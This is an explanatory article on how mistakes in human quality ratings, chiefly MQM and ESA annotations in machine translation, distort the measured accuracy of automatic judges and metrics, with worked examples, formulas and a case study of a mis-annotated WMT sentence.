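# Errors in human quality ratings and their effect on the measured accuracy of automatic judges and metrics

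## How experts rate texts and how judges are scored against them

Automatic evaluators grade text written by other software. A developer may use one to choose between two translation systems, or to compare thousands of chatbot answers, too many for people to read. A metric is any automatic procedure that gives a text a quality score. Some metrics count the words that a translation shares with a human translation, and others run a model trained on earlier human ratings. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess a text.

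Researchers test a judge by having human experts rate a set of texts, running the judge on the same texts and measuring how well the two agree. This is called meta-evaluation, and the experts' verdicts are called gold labels. The judge's measured accuracy is its agreement with the experts, which equals its agreement with the truth only where the experts were right. When an expert overlooks a mistranslation or marks a correct word as wrong, the measured accuracy of a judge that got it right goes down.

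Machine translation has the most detailed gold labels of any field. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects translations from many systems, has people rate them, and ranks automatic judges and metrics by how well they match the ratings.

### Marking errors one by one

The most elaborate rating procedure in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which began as a general catalogue of translation errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for machine translation research and also found that professional translators ranked systems very differently from crowd workers.

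The rater is a professional translator who reads the source and translation side by side, in the context of the whole document. Freitag and colleagues told raters to accept a phrase that looks doubtful alone but works in the document, and to mark one that would be fine elsewhere but is wrong here. For each error, the rater highlights the faulty text (the error span) and picks a category and a severity.

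Five categories cover most of what follows:

- Mistranslation: the words do not mean what the source means. German *Bank* can be a bank or a bench, and "the bench lowered its rates" picks the wrong one.
- Omission: content from the source is missing, as when "customers on a fixed rate" becomes "customers".
- Grammar: "the bank have lower its rates".
- Terminology: a non-standard term for the field, such as "leading interest" for a central bank's policy rate.
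- Style: correct but awkward, such as "the bank carried out a lowering of its rates".

Raters decide severity separately. A major error may mislead the reader, usually because it changes the meaning. Readers would notice a minor error but would not be misled by it. Raters can also log a personal preference as neutral, which carries no penalty.

Researchers then convert the marks into a penalty score. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. Punctuation errors that change the meaning, like the missing comma in "Let's eat grandma", count as major. If a segment (the sentence or paragraph under review) is too garbled for the rater to pick out separate errors, the rater marks all of it as a non-translation, which adds 25 points. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the highest possible penalty. When several people rate a segment, the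 researchers average their totals. WMT usually puts a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better.

These weights are conventions. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between stable system rankings and the power to tell systems apart.

Every calculation below uses one invented dataset. Three systems, A, B and C, translate two German sentences about a bank: *Die Bank hat am Dienstag ihre Zinsen gesenkt* (1) and *Kunden mit Festzins merken davon nichts* (2).

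| | Translation | Expert's marks | Gold score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The bank lowered its interest rates on Tuesday. | none | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | The bank has lowered its interest rates on Tuesday. | "has lowered": minor grammar | −1 | 0 |
| C1 | The bench has lowered its interest rates on Tuesday. | "bench": major mistranslation; "has lowered": minor grammar | −6 | −5 |
| A2 | Customers on a fixed rate will notice no difference. | none | 0 | −1 |
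| B2 | Customers will notice no difference. | major omission | −5 | −5 |
| C2 | Customers with party interest will notice no difference. | "party interest": major mistranslation | −5 | −10 |

C1 has one major and one minor error, so its score is −5 − 1 = −6.

### Simpler labels

MQM takes trained experts a lot of time. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper procedure, ESA. The rater still marks error spans and calls each one major or minor, but assigns no categories. Omissions leave nothing to highlight in the translation, so they get a special tag. The rater then looks over the marks and enters a score from 0 to 100. In WMT's 2025 campaign, the scale had four labelled points: 0 for "broken", 33 for "flawed", 66 for "good" and 100 for "perfect" (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation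 Systems*). An ESA rater might highlight the same words in C1 as the MQM rater did and then enter 40.

Kocmi and colleagues had reasons beyond cost for letting the rater choose the score. An MQM total grows with the length of the text, so repeating a passage that has two major errors changes its score from −10 to −20, although the quality is the same. One mistake can also be marked as several errors. In their example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for typing something in. The wrong verb also led to the wrong auxiliary, so the rater marked two errors for one mistake, and gave the sentence a score of 70.

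ESA has since become WMT's main source of gold labels. In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. WMT (2026) switched to a contrastive version of ESA, in which the rater sees three systems' outputs at once.

Labels in other fields carry less information. People who rate summaries often give each one a number from 1 to 5 for a quality such as coherence. In fact checking, raters mark whether a source document supports a claim. For preference data, which developers use to train and test chatbots, raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one.

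### Turning agreement into a score

With yes/no labels, the obvious measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge and the gold label agree. WMT (2026) introduced a yes/no task for translation, in which the judge decides whether a translation is free of errors. The gold answer is yes only if the human score is at least 85 and the rater marked no spans. In the invented dataset, where a score of 0 means no errors, the judge and the expert agree on four of the six translations (all but B1 and A2), so accuracy is 0.67.

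A judge that labeled every translation "contains errors" would also get 0.67, because four of the six contain errors. WMT therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that always gives the same answer. The judge in the table gets 0.25.

The traditional measure for numerical scores is correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and is 0.83 here. Spearman's does the same with ranks instead of scores, and is 0.73. Kendall's compares how many pairs of texts the two sets of scores put in the same order with how many they put in the opposite order.

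Pooling all six translations mixes two abilities, though. A judge can achieve some correlation by detecting that one source sentence is harder than another, even if it can't tell a good translation of either sentence from a bad one. WMT therefore compares translations of the same source, which gives three pairs for each source in the table. On source 1, the judge agrees with the expert that A and B are both better than C, but ties A with B where the expert prefers A. On source 2, it agrees with the expert on how A compares with B and C, but puts B above C where the expert ties them. The judge is therefore right on four of six pairs, an accuracy of 0.67.

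Ties are common in gold scores because good systems often produce several flawless translations of one sentence, all of which score 0. A trained metric may give the same translations 0.812, 0.809 and 0.811. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) showed in *Ties Matter* that existing ways of handling ties had weaknesses and that developers could sometimes game them. They proposed giving metrics credit for correctly predicted ties and setting a threshold for each metric, below which a difference in scores counts as a tie.

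Researchers often want to know which system to use, so they also average each system's scores. The expert's averages are 0 for A, −3 for B and −5.5 for C, and the judge's are −0.5, −2.5 and −7.5. Both sets of averages put the systems in the same order, so pairwise accuracy over the three pairs of systems is 1.00 and doesn't reflect the judge's mistakes on single translations.

This hides how sure each side is. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which became WMT's official system-level measure the same year. For each pair of systems, one shuffles at random which system produced which translation and recomputes the gap between the averages. The share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value. It lies near 0 if the first system is clearly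 better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and around 0.5 if there is little to choose. The judge's credit for the pair is

1 − |p(gold) − p(judge)|

and soft pairwise accuracy is the average credit over all pairs.

Two source sentences allow only four shuffles, few enough to do by hand:

- A against B: the expert prefers A on both sources, and only one arrangement in four matches the real gap, so p is 0.25. The judge has a tie on source 1, so two arrangements match and p is 0.5. The credit is 0.75.
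- A against C: p is 0.25 for both, and the credit is 1.
- B against C: the tie is now the expert's, so p is 0.5 for the gold and 0.25 for the judge. The credit is 0.75.

The average is 0.83. Thompson and colleagues used 1,000 random shuffles on real data. They found that soft pairwise accuracy also separates metrics better than plain pairwise accuracy. In one 2022 comparison of 21 metrics, the plain version produced only 11 different scores, while the soft version produced 21.

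None of these measures shows whether the judge found the right errors, so researchers also compare the spans that the judge and the expert marked. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) treats each side's marks as a set of character positions and measures the overlap. Suppose that in C1 the judge marked only "The bench", as a major error. That is 9 characters, counting the space. The expert marked 16, in "bench" and "has lowered", and 5 of these overlap with the judge's. Precision, the share of the judge's characters that the expert also marked, is 5/9 or 0.56. Recall, the share of the expert's characters that the judge also marked, is 5/16 or 0.31. Character F1 combines the two as 2 × 5 / (9 + 16) = 0.40. In the 2025 campaign, an overlap with the wrong severity earned half credit, so a judge that had marked "The bench" as minor would have scored 0.20.

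The same marks score differently under other rules. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), the main measure pairs spans and gives full credit to any pair that shares at least one character. The judge then has a precision of 1, a recall of one half and an F1 of 0.67. WMT (2026) chose a compromise that pairs spans one to one but scales the credit by the overlap, which gives 0.53. WMT also counts a minor error as a quarter of a major one, so the judge loses less for missing "has lowered" and the score rises to 0.66.

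### Error, disagreement and the limits of the guidelines

All these calculations assume that the gold column is correct. A gold label is in error if a careful, informed reviewer applying the same guidelines would reject it. In an MQM mark, the span, category and severity can each be wrong separately. Raters who reviewed earlier work in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) could change any of these, delete the mark, or add one that the first rater had missed. Calling "bench" a minor error in C1 would be a label error, because the word changes the meaning and the guidelines classify such errors as major.

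A probable real case appears in *M-MAD* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2024). A Chinese review of a watch ends by saying that it is nice to wear and makes an impressive gift. The English translation, as printed there, omits both remarks. The gold annotation lists four minor style errors, on "time", "on", "12" and "number", for a score of −4. It lists no omission, although missing content is a standard MQM error. The paper's judge, in which copies of a language model debate each possible error, also gave −4, but two of its four minor errors were for the missing remarks. A measure that compares only scores would record perfect agreement here.

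Two competent raters can label the same text differently without either making a mistake. One may find "will notice no difference" a little flat and mark it as a minor style error, while another may leave it unmarked. ESA allows more of this disagreement than MQM does. Kocmi and colleagues describe ESA as descriptive annotation, which encourages raters to give their own view, and MQM as prescriptive, which holds them to one set of definitions. But MQM raters can still differ widely. When Kocmi and colleagues had a second team apply MQM to WMT translations, the team marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original WMT raters had marked 3.37. They attribute the gap mainly to the different groups of annotators. The counts alone cannot show how much of it came from missed errors and how much from different thresholds for marking an error.

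Rating problems sometimes come from the guidelines. Freitag and colleagues give the example of translating "1 inch" into German, which could be *1 Zoll*, 1 cm or 2.54 cm depending on the purpose, and they chose to leave such cases to the raters. The guidelines also limit raters to five marks, so a sixth genuine error goes unmarked, and a judge that reports it loses precision.

W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines an "issue" as a potential error, typically flagged by software, that no human evaluator has yet confirmed or dismissed as a false positive. A human rater's marks usually go into the answer key without this check. Such a key can leave out many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators annotated translations under a different procedure. Their marks covered 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA raters had found, while the WMT marks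 covered only 21% of theirs. Some of the extra marks may be fussy, but where they are right, a judge that finds the same errors gets a worse score when measured against the WMT marks.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, ask whether a metric that rises in the rankings has become a better evaluator or has only moved closer to the particular raters who produced the gold ratings. The same question applies to the table above, where the judge took a point off A2 and the expert did not. If the expert missed an error, the judge was right about five translations rather than four, and its measured accuracy of 0.67 is too low.

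## The arithmetic of wrong labels

If the expert did miss an error in A2, then the expert wrongly called A2 clean and the judge wrongly called B1 clean. They therefore disagree on two of the six translations, and the judge's measured accuracy is 0.67 although its true accuracy is 0.83. If both had made their mistake on the same translation, they would have agreed on all six, and the judge's measured accuracy would have been 1.00 with the same true accuracy.

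Three numbers are enough to work this out for any yes/no test. Let j be the share of items that the judge gets wrong, e the share with a wrong gold label, and c the share on which both are wrong. The judge and the label are both right on 1 − j − e + c of the items. (Subtracting j and e removes the items in c twice, so one c goes back in.) They also agree when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. That adds c again:

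measured accuracy = 1 − j − e + 2c

The formula is exact when there are two possible labels. With three or more, the judge and the rater can both be wrong and still disagree, because they may choose different wrong labels.

### Unrelated mistakes

Suppose the judge is no likelier to go wrong on a mislabelled item than on any other. The mistakes are then independent, and c is simply j × e. With 10% of the labels wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 95% measures as 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.86, and a judge with a true accuracy of 85% measures as 0.78. Both scores fall, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. Rearranging the formula shows why:

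measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

Every gap in measured accuracy between two judges shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 here. The better judge still scores higher on average if fewer than half the labels are wrong, but a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance.

*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives how many noisy labels are worth one perfect label when estimating a classifier's error rate, assuming independent mistakes and a known rate of mislabelling. The ratio can be approximated by comparing the variances of the noisy and clean estimates. If 10% of labels are wrong, it takes about four noisy labels to match one clean label for a judge with 95% true accuracy, and about two for a judge with 85%.

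Labeling errors also lower agreement between human raters. If two raters each mislabel 10% of items independently, they agree with each other on 82% of items, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 90%. So a judge can agree with one rater more often than a second rater does, simply because it makes fewer mistakes than the second rater.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses this kind of reasoning to cap the raters' own accuracy. Two raters agree at least as often as they are both right. If one rater being right never makes the other less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. The square root of the average agreement over all pairs, including each rater paired with itself, is then an upper bound on the raters' average accuracy. Two raters who agree on 82% of items can therefore be at most 95% accurate on average.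 With many raters at the same agreement rate, the bound falls towards 91%. The bound still holds when raters share mistakes, because shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy.

Raters make some of the same mistakes. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) compares the labels that the organisers of a spam-filtering contest carefully gave to 80,476 messages with two further sets of labels from a project in which web users sorted the same mail. Each set of user labels differs from the organisers' on about 6.9% of messages. Taking the organisers' labels as correct, both sets would be wrong on about 380 messages if their errors were independent, but both are wrong on 1,467. Some messages are hard to classify, and an automatic judge may well mislabel the same ones.

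*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) reviews the small literature on testing with noisy labels. It cites an empirical comparison by Holodnak and colleagues, in which techniques that assumed independent labellers estimated accuracy less reliably as the labellers became more dependent.

### Shared mistakes

Without independence, c can lie anywhere from zero to the smaller of j and e (if j + e ≤ 1). The table shows how this range affects measured accuracy when 10% of the labels are wrong.

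| True accuracy | No shared mistakes | Independent mistakes | As many shared as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |
| 85% | 75% | 78% | 95% |

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, while a judge that reproduces exactly the label errors scores 100% despite a true accuracy of 90%. Compared with a perfect judge, an imperfect one gains an agreement for each mistake it shares with the raters and loses one for each mistake it makes alone. It therefore scores higher than the perfect judge when more than half of its mistakes coincide with label errors.

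The problem is worst for very good judges, because the label errors outnumber the differences the test should detect. In an example from Cormack and Kołcz, 6% of the labels are wrong. A spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can then have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, and a filter with a true error rate of 1.0% anywhere from 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse filter may appear to be the better one. Changing the labels had a much smaller effect in their real data. When they ranked 17 filters by head-to-head comparison, replacing the organisers' labels with one set of user labels swapped only two pairs of neighbours, and using the other set moved the second-placed filter to fourth.

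An automatic judge can pick up raters' mistakes through training. Suppose some raters wrongly believe that "policy rate" is bad English for a central bank's main interest rate, and mark it as an error wherever it appears. A metric trained on their ratings will learn to penalise the phrase. If the same raters then label the test set, the metric will be scored as correct when it repeats their mistake, while a metric that correctly accepts the phrase will be scored as wrong. This can happen even if neither metric was trained on the test data, because the training and test labels contain the same error.

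Unlike systematic errors, random slips, such as a tired rater skipping a line, largely cancel over many training examples because they have no pattern for a model to learn. Cormack and Kołcz report that the best spam filters make fewer errors than user labels contain, even when the filters were trained on labels of the same kind.

In machine translation, Proietti and colleagues cite a metric by Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) that reached exceptionally high agreement with the gold labels because it was explicitly designed to match the raters who produced them. In their own comparison of humans with metrics, Proietti and colleagues kept only segments that separate groups of raters had annotated, because anyone who contributed to both the gold labels and the human baseline could inflate the humans' agreement.

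The effect can also be small. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a language model labelled both the training and the test data for a small classifier, so the two sets should contain the same kinds of error. A model from a different family relabelled the 1,065 test items and agreed with the original labels on 96.5%. Because so few labels were disputed, the classifier could gain little from repeating the first model's errors. On one mixed set of 224 items, it scored 90.2% against the original labels and 89.6% against the independent ones, a difference of one or two items.

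### Missed errors and false marks

Precision, recall and F1 treat the two kinds of label error differently. In a text with ten real errors, a rater might mark seven and make no false marks. A perfect judge marks all ten, but only seven match the rater's marks, so its precision is 7/10, or 0.70. It found everything the rater marked, so its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.70 × 1 / 1.70, or about 0.82. A judge that missed the same three errors as the rater would get an F1 of 1.

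A judge that finds seven of the ten errors, independently of which ones the rater found, will match about five of the rater's marks. Its measured precision, recall and F1 are all 0.70, but its true F1 is 0.82 because everything it marked was a real error. The rater's omissions therefore lower the perfect judge's F1 by 18 points and the weaker judge's by 12, which narrows the gap between them. These figures weight every error equally and give every match full credit.

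The loss could be much larger than this. If the professional translators in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* were scored as a judge, with WMT's marks as the gold labels, the overlap between the two sets of marks would give them a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.21 and an F1 of about 0.34, even if all the translators' marks were correct.

Medical statisticians, who often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one, have studied the same asymmetry. Their word for recall is sensitivity, the share of sick people whom a test identifies. In *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) analyze the case where the two tests' mistakes are independent among the sick and among the healthy. For any new test that does better than chance, measured sensitivity is too low if the older test raises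 false alarms, but correct if the older test's only mistakes are missed cases.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 translations contain an error. A judge flags 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones, which makes 180 correct flags and 80 false ones.

| Rater | Judge's measured recall | Judge's measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Misses 30% of the faulty translations | 0.90 | 0.48 |
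| Flags 5% of the clean translations | 0.77 | 0.71 |

When a rater misses errors, the judge's measured precision falls because many of its correct flags count as false alarms. A rater who flags clean translations lowers the judge's measured recall, since the judge is marked wrong for correctly passing them. Even a 5% rate of false flags lowers recall a lot here because clean translations outnumber faulty ones four to one, so 40 of the 240 translations marked as faulty in the answer key are actually clean.

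If one knows the raters' error rates, one can also use such formulas to calculate true accuracy from measured accuracy, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does under the same assumption of independence.

Mistakes that the judge and the rater share can bias the judge's measured recall, or sensitivity, in either direction. They raise its agreement with the labels above what independent mistakes would give, but Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) show in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* that measured sensitivity can still be too low. Suppose the judge and the rater each give the right answer on 80% of faulty translations and 80% of clean ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag 64% of the faulty translations and 4% of the clean ones. With shared mistakes, these figures might rise to 72% and 12%. If 70% of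 all translations contain errors, the judge's measured recall is then 0.87, above its true value of 0.80. If only 10% contain errors, it is 0.69, because most of the translations that the rater flagged are clean. Raters' false flags therefore matter more as translation systems improve and errors become rarer.

### Noisy scores

For graded scores the counterpart of an error rate is reliability, the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. Write each gold score as the text's true quality plus a rater error. Pearson's coefficient takes how far two sets of scores move together (their covariance) and divides it by how widely each is spread. If the rater's errors are unrelated to the true quality and to the judge's scores, they leave the covariance alone. They do widen the spread of the gold scores, and so they lower the coefficient:

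measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Statisticians call this attenuation. Charles Spearman introduced reliability in a 1904 paper, according to a profile by PMC Lab, a psychology research group. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* proves the result in a few lines, for errors in both sets of scores, and states that more observations will not lessen the effect. Rating 10,000 segments instead of 1,000 gives a more precise estimate of a correlation that is still too low, but collecting more ratings of each segment does reduce the attenuation.

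The formula uses the raters' reliability, which equals the correlation between two raters if they are equally noisy and their errors are independent. Each rater then correlates with the truth at √reliability, and the product of those two correlations is the correlation between the raters. So if two raters correlate at 0.4, a perfect judge correlates with either one at only √0.4, or about 0.63.

Averaging the ratings of k raters raises the reliability from R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). For three raters with R = 0.4, the reliability of the average is 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and a perfect judge would correlate with that average at about 0.82. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) applies the formula to expert ratings of the relevance of news summaries. A single expert's reliability was 0.453 and the average of three had a reliability of 0.713, so a perfect judge could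 correlate with that average at no more than 0.845.

This also explains how a judge can agree with a rater better than a second rater does. In the example with a reliability of 0.4, a second rater correlates with the first at 0.40. A judge whose true correlation is 0.70 correlates with the first rater at 0.70 × 0.63 = 0.44, where 0.63 is a single rater's correlation with the truth. Any judge with a true correlation above 0.63 will therefore agree with the first rater better than the second rater does, even if it is far from perfect.

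Two comparisons outside translation fit this pattern. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people independently scored 168 images. An automatic judge's chance-corrected agreement with each of them was between 0.53 and 0.58, within the range for pairs of humans. Its agreement with the majority verdict of all four was 0.73, higher than for any pair of humans. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labelling studies with language models. In the seven studies where humans agreed least, their agreement with each other averaged 0.28, and agreement between the models and the humans ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, excluding the oldest model. In the other seven, the humans averaged 0.61 and the same models scored between 0.47 and 0.64. The square-root formula doesn't apply exactly to these chance-corrected measures, but noisier labels still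 lower both the humans' agreement with each other and the models' agreement with the humans.

A reported "human ceiling" for judges can mean quite different things. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) computes both the correlation of a typical rater with the average of the others and the correlation that a noise-free model would reach with the average of all the raters. With three raters and a reliability of 0.4, these are 0.48 and 0.82, so a judge at 0.60 would be well above the first and well below the second. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates its upper bounds from the correlation between single participants and the average of all participants. In the same example that comes to 0.77, much higher than 0.48 because each rater's own scores, errors included, are part of the average. A noise-free judge would exceed this bound too,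 and the paper warns that models may exceed its estimates.

The formula fails when raters share errors. If all of them undervalue the same texts, they agree with each other, which raises the reliability, and their shared mistake counts as a real difference between texts. The effect can be large. In the summary data that Narayanan used, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries, and each panel's average had a reliability of around 0.8. Yet one judge correlated at 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' average no better than the judge did.

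Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, so the ratings were not random. They varied with the source article but not detectably with which of the 16 systems had written the summary, so the crowdworkers' agreement was of little use for comparing systems. Correcting for reliability would hardly change the judge's correlation of 0.04. Narayanan's results show that the two panels are not interchangeable, but they don't settle which one is right.

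The experts rated in two rounds and could see their colleagues' first scores during the second. A standard measure of their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may reflect corrected mistakes, but some may reflect deference, which makes ratings more alike without making them more accurate.

Ratings on a bounded quality scale also violate the derivation's assumption that rater error does not depend on true quality. A flawless translation already has the best possible MQM score, so a rater can only err downwards on it, and on the very worst translations a rater can only err upwards. For such data the square root is best treated as an approximation, and it applies to Pearson's coefficient rather than to rank-based measures.

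### One very wrong score

Attenuation describes the effect of many moderate errors, but a single large error can do more harm. Suppose a judge correctly scores five segments whose true scores are 0, −1, −2, −4 and −6. A processing fault then stores a nonexistent major error eleven times on the segment that deserves −1, so its gold score becomes −56. The judge's Pearson correlation with the gold scores drops from 1 to about −0.28, even though all its scores are correct.

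Pearson's coefficient depends on each score's distance from the average, and the wrong label is so far from the average that it almost entirely determines the result. Measures based on rank order are less sensitive. The five segments form ten pairs, and the wrong label places its segment below three that are actually worse, so the judge gets those three pairs wrong and the other seven right.

More data dilutes the outlier slowly. If we copy the five segments 200 times, to get 1,000, and corrupt a single −1 in the same way, the judge's correlation is still only 0.77, even though fewer than 0.2% of the pairs are affected.

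A check against the 25-point maximum would catch a score of −56 but not a good segment that a rater wrongly scored as −25, and in the set of five that one error is enough to lower the correlation to −0.16. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) plots the scores of COMET, a trained metric, against real MQM scores and finds extreme outliers among the segments with the worst possible MQM score. The plots alone can't show whether the rater or the metric was wrong about these segments.

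Outliers can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. When researchers correlate a metric's average scores for whole systems with the average human scores, one terrible system that any metric would recognise can push the coefficient close to 1. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, give this as one reason to prefer counting the pairs of systems that a metric orders correctly.

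### Averages over many segments

Averaging a system's scores cancels most of the random error in them. If a rater's error on a single segment is typically 5 points in either direction, the average over 400 segments is typically off by 5/√400, or 0.25 points. This holds only if the errors are independent across segments and average zero.

A systematic error does not shrink as the test set grows. Suppose system A writes "policy rate" in a tenth of its segments, and raters who dislike the phrase mark it as a major error each time, at five points per error. A then loses half a point on average, whether the test has 100 segments or 100,000. If its rival B writes "key rate", the gap between their scores shifts by half a point in B's favour, and a judge that ranks the two correctly may count as wrong.

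Raters often differ in strictness by this much. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* compared each rater's average with the average of two colleagues on the same segments. The typical difference was 0.3 MQM points for English–German and 0.8 for Chinese–English. If every rater scores all the systems' translations of their assigned segments, a constant difference in strictness shifts all systems' scores equally and cancels in the comparison. If different raters score different systems, the difference in strictness looks like a difference in quality.

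Wei and Jia estimated how much random error matters for system rankings by repeatedly resampling the human ratings for 1,324 pairs of translation systems from WMT's 2016 to 2019 campaigns. Even a metric that always picked the truly better system would disagree with the human verdict on about 5% of pairs. But the effect on real metrics was much smaller. BERTScore, the best of the five they tested, was wrong on 10.2% of pairs, and label noise accounted for only 0.3 points of that.

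If the judge's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the human labels, wrong labels raise the judge's measured error rate by e × (1 − 2j), where e is the share of labels that are wrong and j is the judge's true error rate. This increase is close to zero when the judge is close to guessing, because j is then near 0.5. When humans compare two systems, most of their wrong verdicts are on pairs that are nearly equal in quality. The metrics are also close to guessing on those pairs, so the wrong verdicts add little to their measured error rate.

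Wei and Jia's small figure covers only random error. They define a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human ratings, so a mistake that every rater makes is counted as part of the true quality.

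## Reading individual gold annotations that look wrong

Averaging the ratings won't reveal a mistake that every rater makes, but someone who reads the marks on a single translation may notice it. MQM suits this kind of checking because a reviewer who knows both languages can compare each mark with the source.

### What each fault costs

The invented translation C1, "The bench has lowered its interest rates on Tuesday", should score −6, losing 5 points for "bench" and 1 for "has lowered". Faults in the gold annotation change that score by very different amounts.

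| Fault | Example | C1's gold score |
|---|---|---|
| False mark | The rater also marks "interest" as a minor style error | −7 |
| Missed error | The rater overlooks "bench" | −1 |
| Wrong severity | The rater calls "bench" minor | −2 |
| Wrong category | The rater files "bench" under terminology | −6 |
| Wrong boundary | The rater highlights "has" instead of "has lowered" | −6 |
| Duplicate mark | The rater enters "bench" twice, under two categories | −11 |
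| Recording fault | Software adds two raters' identical totals instead of averaging them | −12 |

A false mark or a missed error usually shifts the score by 1 or 5 points, and a wrong severity shifts it by 4. A wrong category lowers the judge's agreement on categories but rarely changes the score, except when a special weight applies. For example, a minor grammar error filed under punctuation counts as 0.1 points instead of 1, and a major error recorded as a non-translation counts as 25 instead of 5.

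A wrong boundary also doesn't change the score, but it lowers the overlap with a judge that marked the right words. If the judge highlights "has lowered" and the rater highlights only "has", the character F1 for that error is 2 × 3 / (3 + 11), or 0.43. In WMT's 2026 task, judges report the start, end and severity of every error, so a judge can lose credit for marking a boundary more accurately than the rater did.

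Even a one-point annotation error matters when the translations are good. Two flawless translations should tie at 0, but if an annotator wrongly marks a minor error in one, the other gets a better gold score, and a judge that correctly calls a tie is scored as wrong.

### Eighteen marks on one sentence

The main published case is a sentence from WMT's 2023 Chinese–English test set. It appears in an appendix to *M-MAD*, where Feng and colleagues examine labels that differ sharply from their debating judge's scores. The sentence seems to be a customer's complaint about a member of staff. Its gold score is −56, but the judge gave it −2.

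The paper lists the gold marks without their positions, so in the table below we assume that marks of the same kind are listed in the order they occur in the sentence.

| Literal meaning of the Chinese | Translation | Major marks (mistranslation) | Minor marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can never reach this officer yourself | You never get in touch with the Commissioner | "You", "never get" | "Commissioner" (spelling), "Commissioner" (terminology) |
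| and don't know her staff number | you don't know her work number | "you", "her" | "don" (grammar) |
| and there is no direct phone number | you don't have a direct line | "you", "direct line" | "don" (grammar) |
| in short, you can't reach her | you don't get in touch with her | "you", "her" | "don" (grammar) |
| only she contacts you | she gets in touch with you | "she", "you" | "gets" (grammar) |

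Two more minor marks span the last two clauses, one for grammar on "with her, she" and one for awkward style on both clauses. That makes ten major and eight minor marks, which add up to −58 under the published weights, not the −56 printed in the paper.

Most of these marks are wrong. The eight pronouns are all correct. The Chinese has the ordinary words for "you" and "her", and where it leaves out the subject, English needs one. "Direct line" is a normal translation, though "to her" would have made it clearer. "Don't" and "gets" are both grammatical. Not counting the "don" in the fourth clause, twelve marks are false, and they account for 48 of the 58 points.

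The other marks have some merit. "Never get" is a real error and probably a major one, because the customer is complaining that she can't be reached, while the translation reads as if the customer never tries. The human reference, which is also a poor translation, makes a similar mistake. The fourth clause loses "can't" again. The gold mark on "don" there identifies a real error but labels it minor grammar when it is a mistranslation. "Commissioner" is too grand for a customer-service officer and shouldn't be capitalized, but the guidelines allow only one mark per stretch of text. A comma is also too weak to join "with her" to "she gets".

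The gold annotation also misses an error. In the second clause, 工号 means an employee ID number, but it is translated as "work number". An English reader will take that to be her office telephone number, especially since the next clause mentions a phone line.

A lenient reviewer might count the lost "can't" as one major error and "work number" and "Commissioner" as minor errors, for a score of about −7. A strict reviewer might count the lost "can't" as two major errors and "work number" as a third, then add minor errors for "Commissioner" and the missing "only", for a score of −17. The gold score is therefore about 39 to 49 points too low, and the judge's is 5 to 15 points too high.

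Feng and colleagues conclude that their judge's assessment is more reasonable and accurate than the gold annotation. It is closer to correct, but the judge marked only two errors, both minor: terminology on "Commissioner" and awkward style on the last two clauses. It missed the omission of "can't" in the first clause and treated the same omission in the fourth as a matter of style. Feng and colleagues also criticise the gold annotation for marking the last two clauses as awkward, although their judge did the same.

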